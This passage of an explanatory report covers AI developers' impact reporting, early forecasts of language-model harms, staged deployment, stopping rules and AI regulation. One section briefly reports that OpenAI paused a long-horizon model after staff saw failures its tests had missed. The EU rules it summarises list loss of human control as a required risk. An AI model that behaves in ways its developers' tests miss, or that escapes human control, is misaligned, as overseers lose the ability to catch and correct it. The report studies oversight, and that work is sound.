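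The study's tables allow a fairer comparison. The 186 release reports averaged about 0.56, so the 0.77 average probably includes results that developers published later. In about two-thirds of cases, a release report did not mention the subject. When it did, the average score was about 1.7. So even when developers reported something, they gave less detail than outsiders, but the larger problem was that they usually reported nothing.

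Reporting also declined over time. The study's quarterly figures average 0.84 for 2022, 0.58 for 2023, 0.55 for 2024 and 0.42 for the first nine months of 2025. Some of the fall could come from new developers who publish little, since the sample includes only 17 models from 2022. But Reuel and colleagues also found a decline within companies. Meta published detailed results on bias with OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but made only vague statements about it with its most recent model. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

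To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One person from a company said that such evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Toxic output got more attention because business customers worry about their reputations.

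Interviewees also described practical obstacles, saying that many of the subjects lacked good methods and that designing them took a lot of time. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of results on privacy, but not for the decline in environmental reporting. Developers had published those figures in earlier years, so they evidently knew how to produce them.

The scores measure only what developers reported. A company could run thorough tests and publish none of them, and the remarks about avoiding bad publicity suggest that some hold results back. The study did not judge the quality of the published tests, and it left out effects on society, such as those on jobs, inequality and public trust, because they depend on how people use a model. So even a perfect score would not show that a developer had carried out an impact assessment.

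### Recent system cards

In the study's latest figures, for 11 models released between July and September 2025, the average improved to 0.66, from 0.28 in the previous quarter. The reports gave the most detail on sensitive content and bias, very little on environmental impact, and nothing on moderators' working conditions.

Leading companies also test for dangers that these scores don't cover. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with outside safety organisations because those concentrate on subjects such as biological weapons. Anthropic has examined whether Claude Opus 4 could help people obtain such weapons, and how skilled Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, is at cyberattacks. Tests like these can influence a release if a company has decided in advance what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. But they cover only the dangers the company has listed, which are unlikely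 to include effects on schools or newspapers.

Some newer tests address a gap that the Canadian regulators identified. The regulators cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which reports how often the model makes factual errors. When asked for biographies of notable people, the version that reasons before answering had an error rate of 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it. Notable people are the easiest case, because many pages describe them. A model is more likely to invent a story about a private person whose name appears on only a few pages, and the published biography test does not measure how often that happens.

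## Whether long-term effects could have been assessed in advance

Tests before release can show how a model behaves, but they reveal little about schools, newspapers or jobs after millions of people have used it for several years. The argument that developers should have assessed these long-term effects has four premises:

1. The effects were foreseeable.
2. Methods existed to study them.
3. The results could have changed the release.
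4. The duty to carry out the study was the developer's.

The argument fails for any effect where one of its premises is false. By 2021, for example, researchers had documented that language models produced fabricated facts, but the main lists of risks did not mention that newspapers might block crawlers.

### What researchers predicted before ChatGPT

The most thorough early list of risks came from DeepMind, which completed it in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". DeepMind (2021) presented the list alongside research on its large model, Gopher.

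OpenAI had heard many of the same warnings. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the October 2020 workshop on GPT-3. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned from two years of offering GPT-3 to customers.

The table compares some of the expectations in these documents with what happened.

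| Effect | Expectation before ChatGPT | Situation by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements that users believe | Already observed | Most common hazard in a review of incidents | Hit |
| Stereotypes | Already observed | Present in newer models | Hit |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Anticipated | Signs of it in a small share of a very large user base | Hit |
| Censored web text affecting models | One sentence | Documented for Chinese state media | Hit |
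| Students using models for their work | One sentence on exam cheating | A quarter of American teenagers by 2024 | Hit, but scale missed |
| Machine-written web text | A passing remark | Signs of AI in about 35% of new pages | Partial hit |
| Political disinformation as the main misuse | Chief worry | Real, but other misuse was common | Mostly failed |
| Rapidly growing demand for translators | Official projection | Much lower official projection | Failed |
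| Publishers shutting out AI crawlers | Absent | A third of news outlets block OpenAI's | Miss |

Weidinger and colleagues expected false statements to persist because a model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence may be untrue. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, later reviewed publicly reported failures of AI applications and found that misinformation was the most common hazard. Weidinger and colleagues also argued that a model right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one right half the time, because people will rely on it more. This concern applies more to today's chatbots than to GPT-3.

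They also worried that people would treat chatbots as human and turn to them for psychotherapy. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month.

Education got much less attention than it turned out to need. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned exam cheating once, in a passage on fraud, and the workshop's participants briefly noted that models might change how people write and mark essays. Pew Research Center found that 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork by 2024, double the share in 2023. Not all of this use was cheating, but there was enough of it to affect how teachers set homework.

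The predictions about misuse were the least successful. OpenAI's early assessments focused on political disinformation, but by 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 in many other ways. Some had used it to write spam for dubious medical products, and others to act out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on how often customers broke the rules.

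Weidinger and colleagues cited a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that demand for translators would grow rapidly despite better software. The bureau's projection for 2023 to 2033 was only about 2% growth. Weidinger and colleagues also thought widespread unemployment fairly unlikely in the short to medium term, and were more worried about inequality and worse jobs. It is too early to judge their prediction about unemployment.

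These results support only a weak version of the claim that the effects were foreseeable. A list of 21 broad risks is bound to include many things that later happen, and several of the risks that did occur were problems researchers had already seen. The list gave no probabilities, sizes or dates. A later version, which *The AI risk repository* (2024) reproduces, still marked fraud, surveillance and help with cyberattacks as "anticipated", so a reader could not tell which was likely to come first. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that they would miss risks that become apparent only over time, and they left out any that depended on abilities several years away.

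Developers could therefore have known what kinds of effects to look for, but not how large they would be. That was enough reason to start measuring. For example, a company can ask teachers what would happen if most students used a chatbot, even if it cannot predict how many will.

### The Collingridge dilemma

It is harder to say whether methods existed to study these effects. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, its developers can change it easily, but they don't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions depend on the technology, and changing it is difficult and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become visible only after people have deployed a technology widely and built it into social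 and economic life.

For example, no test of a model could have revealed how many newspapers would block AI crawlers. By the time anyone could count the newspapers that did, developers had already trained on years of archived articles, and people had downloaded open-weight models that nobody could withdraw.

However, the dilemma does not excuse ignoring faults that were already known, or imply that developers should simply release a product and wait. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge advised proceeding in small steps, keeping the technology flexible and learning from mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

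In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that trying harder to predict the future has its own dangers, because people tend to focus on dramatic scenarios, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume the planet, and overlook duller problems that are more likely. OpenAI's early focus on propaganda was a much milder case, since propaganda was a realistic threat, but it also left the company less prepared for medical spam.

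### Which effects were measurable

The difficulty of studying an effect depended mainly on how many people had to use the model before the effect appeared. Developers could test for problems such as abusive output, stereotypes and invented facts without any users. Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10 million, a test of 10,000 requests has only a 0.1% chance of finding one, but a billion requests from the public would produce about 100.

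Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the risk of rare unwanted behaviour from small tests. For each request, they measure the probability that the model responds with that behaviour. The highest probability they find rises predictably as they test more requests, so they can estimate it for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested. The method came out more than two years after ChatGPT, and it doesn't forecast how people will react to what a model writes.

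Assessing other effects requires users, but only a modest number. A developer could have given a chatbot to some classes and compared their work with that of similar classes without one, or observed how people confided in it. Social scientists had used both methods for decades. Developers controlled access to powerful chatbots, and Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that there was little research on how people interact with them, partly because few researchers in that field had access to one.

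A small trial cannot show effects on the whole web or the job market. A thousand people using a chatbot for a year will not write enough pages to change the web, and employers will not reorganise an industry around a trial. Participants in the 2020 workshop agreed that it would be hard to measure whether language models benefited society. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its several internal studies of social impact had "often raised more questions than answers". Before ChatGPT, nobody had a reliable method for predicting the size of these effects.

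An assessment could have described the long-term effects in advance and identified who would be affected. Interviews with publishers in 2020 would probably have shown that many objected to unpaid use of their articles, though not how many would eventually block crawlers.

### The case for gradual deployment

OpenAI responds to this uncertainty by releasing models gradually and learning from what happens. In 2022, the company described analysing risks before release, starting with a small group of users, piloting new uses, monitoring activity and reviewing incidents afterwards. GPT-3 began as a private test, and OpenAI reviewed what customers planned to build and limited how much text they could generate. The company found kinds of misuse that its forecasts had given little weight, which is good evidence for this approach.

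OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues more broadly that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give people and institutions time to adapt and to put regulation in place. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the company's early caution with GPT-2 to its former belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. The company now expects steady progress, in which case, it writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

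Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on GPT-2's release, accused the company of rewriting its history. Brundage objected that the new account favours release unless a danger is immediate and proven. The record supports Brundage on GPT-2, because its staged release was already gradual deployment. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that staging the release would let OpenAI learn from the smaller versions and give the public time to adapt.

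The model behind ChatGPT was only a modest improvement on those OpenAI's customers had been using, but the company released it to the public all at once and for free. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI products gained 1.2 billion users in three years. The sudden growth in users mattered more to schools than the small improvement in the model.

### Stopping rules and measurement

Releasing a product in stages helps to assess its effects only if somebody measures them and is prepared to stop the release. Van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and proposes 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. They include monitoring, a willingness to change or stop the experiment, deliberate expansion in steps, and a clear division of responsibility. The people affected should also be informed, have a say, be able to withdraw, and receive compensation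 for any harm that cannot be reversed.

OpenAI's early handling of GPT-3 met several of these conditions, at least for its customers, but ChatGPT's launch met fewer. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview", and users could stop using it. But teachers could not opt out of the effects of their students having chatbots, and people who wrote web pages had no say in whether OpenAI trained on those pages.

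OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new model for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the pause but warned that a developer that keeps patching symptoms is "sitting on a time bomb", and that this approach works only if the developer uses it to find the underlying problem.

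The pause is also a poor guide to slow social effects, because it involved few users and failures that staff could see. If students gradually become worse at writing, no single event prompts a company to stop. A developer therefore needs to choose a measure and a limit beforehand. For example, before offering a homework assistant to every school, a developer could test it in 50 schools for a year. It could promise not to expand if their pupils did clearly worse in supervised exams than pupils in 50 similar schools without the assistant.

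The public also benefits more from what companies learn through deployment if the companies publish it. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that the use of models after release and their effects on the economy were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Schools and governments may therefore never find out much of what a company learns from its users.

### Environmental assessments and drug trials

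Other industries study effects in advance. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to assess major projects that could significantly affect the environment. Before an agency approves a highway, it has to describe the likely damage and compare alternatives, including not building it. The agency may still approve a harmful project, but it must consider the harm while it can still change the plan.

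A study like those done before a motorway is built would have required OpenAI to write down alternatives for ChatGPT, such as launching in one country or waiting until schools had prepared. But a chatbot's effects are harder to assess in advance. Assessors know where a motorway will go, so before building starts they can count the birds, measure the noise and identify the people who live nearby. A chatbot has no site, its users keep finding new purposes for it, and the developer may replace the underlying model within months.

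Drug trials are a better example of expanding in steps. Researchers usually start with a few dozen people, then move to hundreds and often thousands. They decide in advance what to measure, and they compare patients who take the drug with patients who do not. In many large trials, an independent committee can recommend stopping early if the drug proves harmful. A regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug, and monitoring continues afterwards because even a trial with thousands of patients can miss rare or slow side effects.

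Van de Poel explains why the rules for medical trials don't transfer directly to technology. Medical risks mostly fall on individual patients, who can give or refuse consent. A new technology can affect everyone, so requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto, however great the benefit to others. Its risks may also be completely unknown, which makes informed consent impossible, and often no single experimenter is in charge. Van de Poel therefore suggests replacing individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body.

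Fair comparison groups are also hard to find, because a chatbot can affect people who don't use it, whereas a blood pressure pill affects only the patients who take it. If half a class uses a chatbot, the teacher may change the homework for everyone, so the other half is no longer a fair comparison. Researchers can deal with this by comparing whole schools or districts, but they can't do the same for the web because there is no second web to compare it with.

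### Whether findings could have changed a release

The best evidence that an assessment could have changed GPT-3 comes from OpenAI. The company wrote in 2022 that it had at first seen the model as an internal research project, and so was "not as aggressive" in filtering toxic training data as it might otherwise have been. If it had assessed GPT-3 as a product before training it, it would probably have filtered the data more strictly, as it did for later models.

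Weidinger and colleagues recount that Amazon abandoned a program for ranking job applicants because it had learned a bias against women from the company's past hiring. Amazon found that the program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". It corrected the program for such terms, but the bias continued in other forms.

Competition is the main reason for doubt. Participants in the 2020 workshop thought a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. OpenAI had already given a similar reason for releasing the full GPT-2. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, another company would probably have released a similar product, and students would have used that instead.

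This weakens the case for cancelling a release more than the case for assessing it. Nine months is about one school year, long enough for many teachers to change how they set essays. Some remedies would have required no delay. For example, OpenAI could have let site owners block its crawler before training GPT-3, instead of years later.

### Whose duty it was

Weidinger and colleagues, who were working for a developer of language models at the time, argued that much of the responsibility fell on such developers. Few outsiders could afford to train such a model or had full access to one, and the time between research and a finished product was short. Often the same organisation built both the model and the product, so nobody else could study the risks early.

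Some participants in the 2020 workshop partly disagreed. They thought companies like OpenAI lacked the standing to decide for society which biases were acceptable. One also warned that letting companies decide which jobs to automate would probably turn out badly. A developer judging its own product has a conflict of interest and may know little about schools or newspapers. Reuel and colleagues write that evaluating a finished application requires knowledge of its setting that the model's developer often lacks.

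These objections concern who should judge the results, not who should make a study possible. Only the developer could provide early access and usage data or delay the launch. Universities, schools and regulators could have done much of the research, and a public body could have weighed the results. Employers and others who adopt a model also have duties. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where people may use a tool in ways its engineers never intended. The developer therefore had a duty to enable an assessment and pay attention to it, but not necessarily to carry out all of it alone.

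### What law and agreements require

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, only one of the rules in the table applied.

| Rule or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach training data? | Does it reach slow social effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | In force since 2018 | Yes, if they include personal data | Only through the use of personal data |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force for new general-purpose models since 2025 | Yes | Possibly |
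| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not directly | No, only catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not directly | No, only catastrophic risks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Not directly | Probably not |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31 | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

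Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to carry out an assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must explain why the use is necessary, assess the risks and describe its safeguards. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. Collecting personal details from across the web to train a model would probably require such an assessment. The assessment could cover discrimination as well as privacy, but probably not students' writing skills or the growth of machine-written pages. The law does not require the organisation to publish it.

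Besides the public summary of training content, the EU AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep records of where their data came from, how they filtered it and how they checked it for bias. The EU's AI Office can ask to see these records. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines broadly to include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole.

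The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, such as to public mental health or democracy. The second requirement could cover slow social effects, but it leaves much of the judgement to the company. A separate part of the Act makes certain users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, responsible for assessing effects on fundamental rights, rather than the model's developer.

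California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways, such as through a weapon or a cyberattack. A gradual decline in reading skills or local news would not count, however much damage it did, because it is not a single incident. The law doesn't specifically require developers to assess training data, although a framework might mention filtering weapons knowledge out of the data.

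New York's RAISE Act will similarly require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety framework, but if the framework covers only catastrophic risks, the auditor is unlikely to examine anything else.

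In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily committed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. To meet the December deadline, the companies will have to hire auditors before they know whether the standards will mention training data or effects on society.
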